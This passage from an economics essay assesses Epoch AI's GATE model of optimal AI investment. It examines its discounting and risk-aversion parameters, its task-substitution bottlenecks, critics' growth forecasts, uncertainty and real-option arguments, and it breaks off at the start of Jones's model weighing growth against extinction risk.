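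The published estimates are also biased, which is a larger problem. *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, 2015), a separate analysis of the same 2,735 estimates, found that researchers too often discard negative or statistically insignificant results, which raises the average by about 0.5. After correction, the average from economy-wide data is zero, which would mean that people don't respond to returns at all. The corrected estimate from studies of individual households is 0.3–0.4 for people who own financial assets, or an η between 2.5 and 3.3. Havranek concludes that elasticities above 0.8 are inconsistent with most of the evidence. GATE's 0.69 is below that limit but about twice the corrected estimate for asset owners.

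An η of 3 is therefore at least as well supported by household behavior as GATE's 1.45. However, almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary times, when expected returns changed by a few percentage points, so we can only guess how people would respond to a safe return of 30 percent.

Other methods give results closer to GATE's. Moore and Vining argue that market behavior is a poor guide to what society should do, partly because many people can't borrow freely, choices are often inconsistent, and the wealthy influence markets the most. They instead use evidence on how much an extra dollar matters to rich and poor people. Surveys of happiness and income in more than 50 countries imply an η of about 1.26.

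Tax schedules provide another estimate. If a government designs income tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of wellbeing, then

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

A tax rate of 22 percent on a person's total income and 30 percent on the last dollar implies an η of 1.4. U.S. estimates using this method range from 1.35 to 1.43. The result depends on which taxes and taxpayers researchers include, and legislators have many aims besides equal sacrifice.

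These methods suit different purposes. Predicting how much people will invest in AI requires knowing how they behave, which favors an η of about 3. When advising them how much to invest, it makes more sense to ask how much extra consumption would improve the lives of people who are already rich, and 1.45 is then a reasonable choice. GATE mixes the two approaches, because its β comes from guidelines for governments and its η mainly from household behavior.

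GATE also uses η for risk aversion, which may need a different value. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, look only at studies that separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift consumption over time. After correcting for publication bias, they find an average risk aversion of 1 in economics and 2–7 in finance.

### Should anyone save that much?

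Economists worried about implausibly high optimal saving long before AI. The British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who formulated the planner's problem in 1928, thought it ethically indefensible to value the wellbeing of later generations less than our own. His view implies a β of zero, but according to Moore and Vining, a planner with that β and an η of 1.35 would save almost 75 percent of income.

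That figure is 1/η, the same limit as in the table of saving shares. In a Y = AK economy where capital doesn't wear out, the formula is

saving share = (1 − β/r) / η

so the discount rate matters only in relation to the return. The planner saves 1/η if β is zero, and almost as much if r is very large. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed to solve Ramsey's problem with a β of about 1 percent. If the return is 2 percent, this halves the saving share, from 74 to 37 percent. If AI raises the return to 30 percent, it lowers the share only to 72 percent. High returns therefore bring Ramsey's problem back, even for planners who discount the future.

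The dispute resumed in 2006 over the *Stern Review*, a report on climate change that the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government. The *Stern Review* warned that failing to spend 1 percent of world output a year on reducing emissions could eventually cost up to 20 percent of output. Critics objected that this result relied on a discount rate of only 1.4 percent. Stern had set β at 0.1 percent, to allow for the chance of human extinction, and η at 1.

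William Nordhaus argued that the preferences assumed in a model should be consistent with the returns people earn on their investments. His discount rate was about 4.5 percent, according to Drupp and colleagues. Damage of $1,000 that occurs a century from now is worth about $250 today at Stern's rate and $11 at Nordhaus's.

Partha Dasgupta accepted Stern's low β but objected to his η. He calculated that Stern's values would require people to save 97.5 percent of output in a simple economy with a return of 4 percent. Raising η to 3 reduces this to about 33 percent. Dasgupta's objection is the more useful one for AI because, once returns are very high, raising η lowers the saving share a great deal, while raising β barely lowers it.

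The world actually saves about 27 percent of its output, far less than the 65 percent in the first example. But this doesn't mean that GATE's preferences are wrong, because people today don't have access to returns of 30 percent. A fairer test is to apply the same preferences to an ordinary economy, where returns fall as capital accumulates. If capital earns a share α of income, the best long-run plan there is

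saving share = α × (g + δ) / (β + ηg + δ)

With GATE's α of 0.35 and growth of 2 percent a year, the formula gives a saving rate of 21 percent for a β of 5 percent and 26 percent for the corrected β of 2.1 percent. The second figure is very close to the world's actual saving rate, so present saving doesn't refute these preferences. The extreme results come from combining them with a return far above any that people have experienced, so GATE's results differ from actual investment mostly because investors expect lower returns.

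The behavior of fast-growing countries is more relevant. China has invested more than 40 percent of its GDP in most years since the mid-2000s while incomes rose quickly, although in theory people who expect to become much richer should save little. The 41 percent implied by an η of 3 is therefore within the range that a large country has reached, but 65 percent is well above it. China is an imperfect comparison because state policy holds down household consumption there, and people may save more when they have little insurance against illness or old age. Even so, its record suggests that expecting to become richer reduces saving by less than the formula implies.

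### One household for the whole world

All these calculations assume a single representative household whose consumption equals the world average, so they don't show who pays for AI and who benefits. Standard discounting models also make this simplification. Greaves surveys the ethical foundations of these models in *Discounting for climate change*.

The difference between generations is probably smaller for AI than for climate change, because most people alive today will live to see full automation if it is ten or twenty years away. But a 75-year-old who consumes less for the next fifteen years may get nothing in return. Individuals often discount the future because they might die before it arrives, and Zhuang and colleagues describe a long debate about whether society, which outlives them, should do the same. This question doesn't arise in GATE, which assumes that the household lives forever.

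The difference between owners and workers is larger. After full automation, most income could go to the people who own chips, buildings and land. Suppose everyone starts with the same consumption and AI doubles the average, but four fifths of people lose half of theirs while the remaining fifth get eight times as much. In a model with a single representative household, this is the same as everyone's consumption doubling. If we instead add up each person's wellbeing using GATE's η of 1.45, it is as bad as a 30 percent cut in everyone's consumption.

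Workers and owners would also disagree about how much to save. With GATE's preferences, an owner who expects consumption to grow by 20 percent a year needs a return of 34 percent to justify saving another dollar. A worker who expects automation to cut consumption by 5 percent a year should be willing to save even at a return of −2 percent. The argument that people should consume more now because they will soon be rich applies only to those who will be rich, and many of the others have little to save.

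Financial markets could narrow the gap if workers bought shares in AI firms before their wages fell. Golub's point that markets can match the planner's solution requires "sufficiently complete markets", in which people can insure against risks such as falling wages. People who have no savings or haven't been born yet can't buy that insurance.

Governments could also redistribute the gains. Phil Trammell and Anson Ho classified the main proposals in an Epoch AI newsletter in June 2026. A planner who can redistribute freely may treat the world as one household. Without redistribution, a dollar of future output adds much less wellbeing if it goes to someone already rich. At an η of 1.45, an extra dollar adds only about 1/28 as much wellbeing for a person who consumes ten times the average as for a person with average consumption. The best AI share therefore depends partly on tax and ownership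 rules, which GATE leaves out.

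## Whether the returns to automation are as high as assumed

People who agree about discounting can still disagree about the returns to automation. In GATE, automation yields very high returns long before AI can do everything. Many economists who doubt that returns would be so high accept that AI will become very capable, but they expect output to be limited by the work that AI can't do or that firms are slow to hand over to it.

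### Unlimited labor for 30 percent of tasks

Suppose AI supplies unlimited labor for 30 percent of all tasks, while the other 70 percent still need people. Suppose also that the people whose tasks AI takes over stay put and don't find other work. In GATE's formula, the combined labor input then rises by a factor of

0.7^(1/ρ)

In GATE, an infinite amount of free labor for almost a third of the world's work would multiply the combined labor input by 1.73 if the substitution parameter ρ is at its default of −0.65. At −5, the lowest value GATE allows, it would add only 7 percent.

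If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1.43 times as many people, and the factors rise to about 2.5 and 1.5. At a ρ of −5, nearly all of the gain comes from AI freeing people to change jobs.

### Where the default value comes from

Erdil and colleagues base the default value of ρ on a 2019 study by Knoblach and colleagues of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. This elasticity, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of machines to workers when their relative price changes by 1 percent. The study estimates that σ is 0.45–0.87 over the long run. Since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, that range corresponds to values of ρ from −1.22 to −0.15. The average of these two endpoints is −0.69, although *GATE* gives it as −0.65.

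There is good reason to think this value is too high. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that firms respond to cheaper machines both by using more of them for tasks that machines already do and by automating more tasks. Estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor capture both responses, so the elasticity between tasks alone must be lower, and Jones and Tonetti use 0.3.

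*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 and uses a value of 0.5. The paper comes from a research institute at the AI company Anthropic.

| ρ | Elasticity between tasks | Used by | Combined labor, 30% automated, workers stay put | 30% automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 | 0.61 | GATE (default) | 1.73 times | 2.5 times | 350 times |
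| −1 | 0.5 | Korinek and colleagues | 1.43 times | 2.0 times | 100 times |
| −2.33 | 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 1.17 times | 1.7 times | 27 times |
| −5 | 0.17 | GATE (lowest allowed) | 1.07 times | 1.5 times | 16 times |

Jones and Tonetti also cite the history of computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share would have risen as it got cheaper. This evidence mostly predates the AI boom, during which computing infrastructure's share of US GDP has doubled. However, firms are investing because they expect future income, so the boom doesn't yet show that AI is a better substitute than earlier computers were.

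Past estimates may not apply to AI for two other reasons. They come from economies where machines became cheaper gradually, whereas the example above assumes an unlimited supply of labor for some tasks. Given enough time, firms can also redesign their work to need less of whatever remains scarce.

In his review for Epoch AI, Golub calls the assumption that ρ is constant a significant limitation. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable, and later supervise or replace them. In that case, a value of ρ estimated early would understate the eventual gains. Golub also notes that AI may create new tasks for people, such as taking part in trials of AI-developed drugs, and this would prolong the bottlenecks.

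The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who host *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, object that GATE uses the same ρ for every pair of tasks. A barber has to both wash and cut a customer's hair, but a podcast works without a transcript. Benzell recommends choosing a low ρ even if most tasks are easy to substitute, because the few that are hard to substitute cause the bottlenecks. This seems right for the short run, when firms can't yet reorganize around those tasks.

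### Growth in GATE before full automation

Growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks, but explosive growth, above 30 percent a year, requires more automation. Potlogea and Ho put the requirement at about 50–70 percent of tasks in their essay for Epoch AI.

They then made the model more pessimistic by applying an R&D wedge of 10, assuming that displaced workers never change tasks, and making investors unsure whether AI could ever do more than 30 percent of tasks. When AI could do 40 percent of tasks, growth still reached 12 percent a year, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. It became explosive around full automation.

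These growth rates depend on how quickly the planner pays for automation. By GATE's formulas, automating 30 percent of tasks instead of 10 percent raises output by at most 51 percent if ordinary capital stays the same. That is 23 percent a year if the change takes two years, but only about 4 percent a year if it takes ten. The growth results therefore aren't independent evidence for heavy investment, because heavy investment produces them.

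The pessimistic test also kept ρ at its default value. If ρ were −5, meaning tight bottlenecks, and workers did not move to other tasks, raising the share of automated tasks from 10 to 30 percent would increase output by only 3 percent in total, however quickly it happened. Immobile workers and tight bottlenecks together reduce the gains from automation much more than either does alone.

Benzell tried the interactive version with the most pessimistic settings he could find and still got growth of 10 percent in 2030. He and Fradkin object that a useful model should allow for a future in which AI doesn't transform growth at all. Potlogea and Ho reply that adding more and more bottlenecks risks forcing the model to produce the result its makers want. That is a fair warning, but leaving out bottlenecks for which there is good evidence carries the same risk.

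### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". They argue that past automation has been extremely valuable but that its benefits arrive slowly. A firm automates a task when machines become as cheap as people, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain comes afterwards, as machines keep improving faster than people. In US business since 1950, they have improved faster by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost.

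They then consider an extreme case in which AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. Output rises by only about 18 percent with their elasticity of 0.3, while the same formula gives 87 percent with GATE's default. Both figures assume that nothing else changes. If displaced workers moved to the remaining human tasks, the gain with an elasticity of 0.3 would be closer to 50 percent, and additional capital would raise it further.

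In their simulations of the future, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. It becomes explosive before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

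The slower simulation relies on a questionable measurement. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks firms automated each year. If the true rate was half as high, the machines' minimum advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. We could then infer very little from the past about how fast automation raises productivity.

Jones (2025) adds in the slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet never raised US growth much above 2 percent a year. Perhaps each only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same. But none of these technologies came close to automating the last human tasks, where most of the gain lies. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

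In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of this but expects automation to come sooner. He predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with the 13 percent he attributes to Jones's fastest scenario.

Checking AI's work might be one weak link. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the remaining 1 percent, human oversight, will prevent growth from accelerating without limit. Growth could still be large, since even with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, the combined labor input could rise about 700-fold if everyone moved into oversight.

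### Physical work and robots

In GATE, full automation includes mining, cleaning, building and nursing, but the planner pays only for computation. Benzell and Fradkin point out that full automation would also require building robots and replacing much of today's equipment. They compare this to electrifying the world's cars, which is still far from complete.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the objection into a growth model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hard for machines. In the model, people keep some physical work if automating it takes a very large amount of computing power and computing power is limited. If computing power is unlimited, they keep it only if machines can't do some essential physical task with any amount of computing power. It is much more plausible that a task takes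 a very large amount of computing power to automate than that it can never be automated, so the robot objection is stronger as an argument about timing than about the distant future.

The robots needed to automate manual work could cost a lot compared with chips. If a robot that replaces one manual worker cost $20,000, a billion of them would cost $20 trillion, close to what GATE's planner spends on AI in the first year. Robots don't count toward the AI investment share, but the same savings would have to fund both robots and chips. Until robots were available, AI could do only cognitive tasks such as office work, so additional chips would earn less.

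### How slowly firms adopt AI

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI capabilities are already growing explosively, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they consider economic growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years and suggest 4–5 percent as a reasonable baseline. Moll has bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

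They recommend thinking about how rich people will be rather than how fast the economy will grow. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles incomes in fifteen years, while growth of 16.6 percent multiplies them by ten in fifteen years and by a hundred in thirty. Someone who finds a tenfold increase in incomes by 2041 absurd should therefore also reject 16.6 percent annual growth over that period.

Moll and Imas agree that a textbook model easily produces double-digit growth, but they argue that this requires all of the following:

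- AI quickly automates work throughout the economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on the things AI can produce, instead of on personal services or scarce physical goods.
- Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The list may make rapid growth look less likely than it is, because these conditions tend to occur together. An AI that could automate most research would probably also help firms adopt it and defend their computers. The strongest item is the speed of adoption. In GATE, digital workers can start on a task as soon as AI can do it and there is enough compute, but as Fradkin notes, organizations often spend years reorganizing around a new technology before their output rises.

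### Adding up savings task by task

Acemoglu's small estimate comes from adding up the savings AI makes possible on individual tasks. Korinek and colleagues use the same approach:

productivity gain ≈ labor's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work done with AI × saving each time

In the middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it for 40 percent of that work, and the saving is 0.45 in logarithms, equivalent to a 57 percent rise in productivity. With a labor share of 0.6, the gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2 percent.

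| Scenario for the US in 2030 | Tasks affected | Work done with AI | Saving | Productivity gain by this formula | GDP above the path without AI | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 3.2% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 14% | 32.4% | 15.4% |

The productivity gain in the extreme scenario is twenty times the gain in the modest one, although no single input is more than three times as large. People who agree on the method can therefore reach very different forecasts. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Acemoglu's upper limit for the productivity gain is 0.66 percent over ten years, slightly below the 0.71 percent that Cunningham reports. The limit falls below 0.53 percent if AI struggles with tasks that depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. Aghion and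 Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his annual rate.

Acemoglu's estimate is most useful as a forecast for AI that makes moderate savings on a limited range of tasks. It is much less useful for AI that can do most tasks, because the formula is an approximation for small changes and assumes that technology outside the affected tasks stays the same.

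### How easily an economy can add capital

GDP rises by more than productivity in all three scenarios because AI makes capital more profitable, which attracts more of it. Korinek and colleagues measure how easily this happens by the percentage increase in the capital stock for every 1 percent increase in what capital earns before depreciation. They set this figure at 3 and also try other values:

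| Capital's response to a 1% higher return | GDP gain, substantial | GDP gain, extreme | Additional capital, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.4% | 21.3% | 33.5% | −9.2% |
| 3% (default) | 8.3% | 32.4% | 56.3% | +9.7% |
| 6% | 9.1% | 37.2% | 67.1% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 43.3% | 82.2% | +30.1% |

Cutting the response to a third of its default value reduces the GDP gain in the extreme scenario from 32.4 to 21.3 percent. Average wages also fall instead of rising, because more of the income goes to scarce capital.

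Even the default looks optimistic. Without AI, the model's US capital stock would be worth about 3.5 years of output, or $117 trillion, in 2030. An increase of 56 percent would add $66 trillion, and building that much between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would take almost $19 trillion a year, more than half of US GDP. By the same calculation, the substantial scenario would take about 14 percent of GDP a year and the modest scenario about 2 percent. These figures cover every kind of capital, and some of the money could come from abroad.

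The model doesn't include saving decisions, so nobody in it has to cut consumption to pay for the buildout. In the extreme scenario, capital earns 8.3 percent a year after depreciation while the economy grows by 15 percent. If consumption grew as fast as the economy, GATE's planner would require a return of about 27 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that linking returns to growth could raise the return on capital substantially, and they plan to add this link in a later version. Whatever the faults of its other assumptions, GATE is better suited to finding an investment share because its planner has to pay for the buildout.

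### AI that does research

The most optimistic view of returns depends on AI improving technology. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector, including research, is enough for explosive growth. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. In their model, AI helps design better chips and software, which provide more AI workers. Those workers do more research and produce more output, part of which pays for more chips.

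Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary production, because diminishing returns to progress have been much weaker for chips than elsewhere. In one illustrative calculation, fully automating software research and automating a little of the rest of the economy leads to unlimited growth within six years.

The 13 percent threshold holds only if there are no bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues use a formula equivalent to a ρ of zero, so an unlimited supply of labor for even a few tasks would make output unlimited. With GATE's default ρ, unlimited labor for 13 percent of tasks raises output by at most 26 percent if ordinary capital stays the same. The 13 percent is therefore better understood as a lower limit. Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important and show that AI can overcome them if it keeps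 taking over new tasks fast enough. They add that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach extreme growth.

GATE starts with 10 percent of tasks automated in 2025, which also casts doubt on the threshold. Erdil and colleagues chose that figure so that the model's spending on compute would match actual spending. If the figure were correct and there were no bottlenecks, the long-run growth rate should already have more than doubled, but US growth is still around 2 percent a year.

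AI is improving quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, and that the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. These trends began before AI could do much research, so they don't show how much AI is now speeding up research.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a lasting acceleration requires AI to take over the remaining human research tasks quickly enough, because those tasks otherwise make up a growing part of the cost of progress. AI also has to need less compute to run over time, so that a fixed amount of compute supports more automated researchers. If their number stays the same, progress slows as new ideas get harder to find.

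Compute for experiments may be another bottleneck. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that when this compute is scarce, an AI researcher is useful only if its ideas are better than those of the best human researchers, because otherwise it just adds to the queue of experiments. Until AI has better research judgment than people, automating research would have a limited effect on the pace of progress.

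Korinek and colleagues find that research adds very little to growth by 2030. In their model, the research budget is a share of GDP, so a 5 percent larger economy spends 5 percent more on research, which raises yearly productivity growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. They say this is probably a lower limit because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, several outside economists who read a draft also thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

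Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the one with the 13 percent threshold. The papers' results differ because their models include different things, and no economy-wide data can yet show which is closer to the truth.

### What each view implies for the AI share

The critics forecast growth and don't calculate an optimal AI share, so the shares below are inferences from their forecasts. Suppose that each year's AI spending produces a permanent gain in output, and that 1 percent more spending makes this gain λ percent larger. The best share is then

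AI share = λ × yearly gain × value today of a permanent gain

With GATE's preferences, a permanent gain is worth about 18 times its first-year amount if growth stays near 2 percent, but only 7 times that amount if growth is 23 percent, because people would be much richer later. The table uses λ values of 0.14, GATE's figure for research spending, and 0.34, DICE-AI's figure for AI capital.

| Forecast | Extra growth from AI, percentage points a year | Value of one year's gain, as a share of yearly output | Implied AI share |
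|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, upper limit | 0.07 | 1.2% | 0.2–0.4% of US GDP |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | about 0.3 | 5% | 0.8–2% of US GDP |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | about 2.5 | 38% | 5–13% of US GDP |
| Jones and Tonetti, like the computer industry, 2030 | 4 | 57% | 8–19% of US GDP |
| GATE, 2027 | 23 | 156% | 22–53% of world output |

GATE's result of 20–24 percent is close to the bottom of the range in the last row, so the formula is a reasonable guide to orders of magnitude. The shares it implies are too high, however, because the formula assumes that AI spending causes all of the extra growth and that the gains arrive immediately.

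If Acemoglu is right, the 2.4 percent of US GDP that five technology firms are spending in 2026 is far too much. Even with the much more patient preferences assumed in DICE-AI, his forecast implies an optimal share of only 0.7–1.7 percent.

The result for Moll and Imas is more surprising, because growth of 4–5 percent would be valuable enough to justify investing far more than firms do now. But if slow adoption limits growth, extra chips would do little to raise it, and λ could be well below 0.14. Current US spending would be about right if λ were 0.06. Slow robotics and scarce human work would also lower λ, because they reduce what the next chip can achieve even if AI is very valuable overall.

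The formula doesn't work for the feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe, because one year's spending makes later spending more productive. Their model suggests a larger share than the table does, with more of it going to chip research. The model doesn't necessarily favor building more data centers now, because some of that construction would cost less in a few years if AI is about to make chips and software much cheaper.

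## Uncertain payoffs and catastrophic risk

GATE's default simulations assume perfect foresight and that nobody comes to harm on the way to full automation. In reality, AI progress could stall and leave the world with data centers it doesn't need, or AI could succeed and cause a catastrophe.

### A planner who isn't sure

*GATE* has an optional setting for the risk that AI stalls. The planner considers several automation curves, each of which gives the share of tasks AI can perform after a certain amount of training. All the curves follow the same line at first, but each levels off at its own ceiling, such as 30 or 60 percent of tasks. The user chooses the ceilings and their probabilities, pᵢ. The planner then looks for the plan with the highest expected welfare:

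maximize Σᵢ pᵢ × (welfare if curve i is correct)

Suppose that the share of tasks AI can perform has a ceiling of 30, 60 or 100 percent, and that all three seem equally likely. While AI performs less than 30 percent of tasks, the evidence fits all three ceilings. Once AI reaches 31 percent, the planner rules out the lowest ceiling and gives each of the others a probability of one half. The simulation keeps a separate plan for each set of ceilings that could still be correct, so this year's decisions allow for what the planner will learn later.

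The drop in first-year AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, mentioned earlier, comes from an Epoch AI run that assumes an R&D wedge of 10 and equal chances that automation stops at 30 percent of tasks or reaches 100 percent. Almost all of the drop is due to the uncertainty about automation, because the wedge alone has little effect.

With GATE's steep adjustment costs, each doubling of first-year spending brings automation forward by roughly the same amount of time, so the best amount to spend is roughly proportional to the value of that time. A 50 percent chance of full automation would therefore halve the investment to about 12 percent of GDP if the planner gained nothing from automating 30 percent of tasks sooner. A share of 15 percent instead suggests that reaching 30 percent sooner is worth about a quarter as much to the planner as reaching full automation sooner.

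That worst case is very favorable, because the planner is certain to automate at least 30 percent of tasks, which can raise output by up to 80 percent even with the same ordinary capital. The assumed worst case can matter as much as the odds of full automation. By the same rule of thumb, a planner who gave full automation only a 10 percent chance would still invest about 8 percent of world output. The figure would be 2.4 percent if AI otherwise stayed at its starting level of 10 percent of tasks.

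Risk aversion also reduces investment, because AI hardware earns the most in the future where people are already rich and value extra money least.

In all of Epoch AI's simulations, even the more pessimistic ones, AI follows the curve that reaches full automation. This doesn't affect first-year investment, which depends only on the planner's beliefs, but it does affect the growth that follows. The simulations therefore don't show what happens if a planner invests 15 percent of world output and automation then stops at 30 percent of tasks.

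Erdil and colleagues allow only one curve to reach 100 percent because they reason that evidence would quickly rule out any other curve that rose at a different speed. This reasoning holds in the simulation, where the planner sees exactly what share of tasks AI can perform, but nobody can measure that share so precisely in reality.

As a result, the planner always knows how much compute full automation takes, although Epoch AI's own range for that threshold spans eight orders of magnitude. Spending trillions on training would be unnecessary at the low end and far too little at the high end. It is unclear whether including this uncertainty would lower the optimal share, because a low threshold would also make hardware for running digital workers valuable almost immediately.

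Wachter and Wachter treat uncertainty differently, as a chance p that productivity in the AI sector jumps by a factor b after firms have decided how much to build. If capital earns a share α of the sector's income, the best amount of capital is proportional to

((1 − p) + p × b^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The estimated jump is about 2.7 times. If capital earns a third of income, a jump that was sure to happen would justify 2.7 times as much capital, and a 50 percent chance of one would justify 1.8 times as much. Firms should therefore build well before they know whether the boom will come. However, the formula assumes that a firm with too much hardware can recover its full value, minus wear.

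### The value of waiting

A buyer of AI hardware usually can't undo the purchase easily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in Fortune (2026) that building or reserving a data center takes one to two years, so a company has to commit before it knows its revenue. If Anthropic bought enough compute for $1 trillion of revenue but earned $800 billion, Amodei expects that it would go bankrupt. The same could happen if the revenue arrived just a year late.

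Economists call the ability to postpone such a decision a real option. An example with two dates illustrates its value. Suppose a planner can buy $100 of AI hardware today or wait a year, when everyone will know whether AI has succeeded. Both outcomes are equally likely. The hardware earns $20 in its first year, and 30 percent of it wears out. If AI succeeds, a full set of hardware will be worth $300 in future benefits, and the planner replaces whatever has worn out. If AI disappoints, the remaining hardware is worth only 20 cents on the dollar. The discount rate is 5 percent.

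| | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending today | $100 | $0 |
| Earnings in the first year | $20 | $0 |
| If AI succeeds: spending next year | $30 | $100 |
| If AI succeeds: value of the full set | $300 | $300 |
| If AI disappoints: value of what remains | $14 | $0 |
| Expected gain, valued today | $54 | $95 |

Building now is profitable, but waiting is better by $41. Raising the value of success from $300 to $3,000 increases both gains equally, so the difference stays at $41, because a planner who waits still receives the value of success. A huge payoff from AI is therefore not enough to justify building now instead of waiting. Building now has to earn something in the meantime, make later expansion cheaper, or bring success forward.

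The first-year earnings needed to justify building now are

$105 − expected value next year of the remaining hardware

where $105 is the price plus a year's interest. If AI succeeds, the remaining hardware is worth what it would cost to replace.

| Situation | Expected value of remaining hardware | First-year earnings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Success certain, prices unchanged | $70 | $35 |
| Even odds, prices unchanged | $42 | $63 |
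| Even odds, hardware gets 24% cheaper | $34 | $71 |
| Even odds, success doubles hardware prices | $77 | $28 |
| Even odds, success triples hardware prices | $112 | none |

With prices unchanged, uncertainty raises the required earnings by $28. For a building that loses 5 percent of its value a year, the same uncertainty would add $38, because more of the investment would be left over if returns from AI were disappointing. Chips wear out faster, which makes them more expensive to own but also limits how long overinvestment lasts.

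The 24 percent price drop in the third row reflects how fast hardware initially improves in GATE. The last two rows represent a rush to build after good news. Under GATE's adjustment costs, a planner who adds 30 percent to the stock of chips this year and 100 percent next year pays more than four times as much per chip next year, which is a strong reason not to wait.

Waiting could also delay success. If it delays success by a year, building now is better when the prize is worth more than about 19 times the cost of the hardware. The size of the prize therefore matters in GATE, where spending determines when automation arrives.

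### When only spending brings answers

The example assumes that the planner will learn the answer whether or not anyone invests in AI. In GATE, the planner learns nothing by waiting, because the curves differ only once training exceeds the lowest ceiling.

Eberly and Crouzet (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, distinguish investments that firms can't easily undo, where uncertainty is a reason to delay, from those that firms must make to learn whether a project will succeed, where uncertainty can be a reason to invest more. They point out that a pharmaceutical company learns whether a drug works only by running trials. The company can abandon the project if the early results are poor, and greater uncertainty makes that option more valuable.

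Some AI spending, such as a larger training run, can reveal what larger models can do. Other spending, such as building more data centers to run existing models, mostly adds capacity. An individual firm can wait for its rivals to run the expensive experiment, but someone has to run it for the world to learn the result.

Under GATE's formulas, the experiment appears cheap compared with the rest of the plan. AI can automate 30 percent of tasks after about 10^31.9 operations. Running models for longer can supply 2.5 of those orders of magnitude, which leaves about 10^29.4 operations for training. At 2025 prices, that training would take $260 billion of hardware running for a year, roughly a hundredth of the planner's first-year spending on AI. Assembling that much hardware quickly would cost far more than the ordinary price, but better software would reduce the amount needed. If learning were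 the main purpose, it would make sense to pay for large training runs first and delay buying most of the hardware for digital workers.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI across its operations now, run a limited pilot, or wait. If future progress becomes harder to predict but no faster on average, waiting and piloting become more valuable. Deploying now does not, because a firm that has already committed can't avoid the bad outcomes. A pilot is better than waiting when what the firm learns from it is worth more than it costs.

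Tewari also finds that faster progress can be a reason to delay. Leaving aside what a firm learns from using AI, this happens when the chance that it will want the technology later is greater than the fraction of future improvements that a system installed today would capture. For chips, rapid software progress favors building now, because it also improves installed chips, while rapid hardware progress favors waiting.

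*Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (2021) examines a firm that can invest in today's technology or wait for a better one that may never arrive. The prospect of a breakthrough always raises the return the firm should require before it invests, and in some circumstances raises it without limit. For AI hardware, the breakthrough could be a much more efficient kind of chip.

None of these models gives an optimal AI share. GATE's 15 percent figure already accounts for the value of future information, but only information the planner gets by building. Information that arrives whether or not the planner builds, such as evidence about how quickly firms adopt AI, would strengthen the case for a slower start.

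### Growth against the risk of extinction

Hardware that nobody needs is a loss the world can recover from. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, society uses advanced AI for T years. Consumption grows at rate g over that time, and each year brings a chance h of extinction. Expected welfare is proportional to

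e^(−hT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

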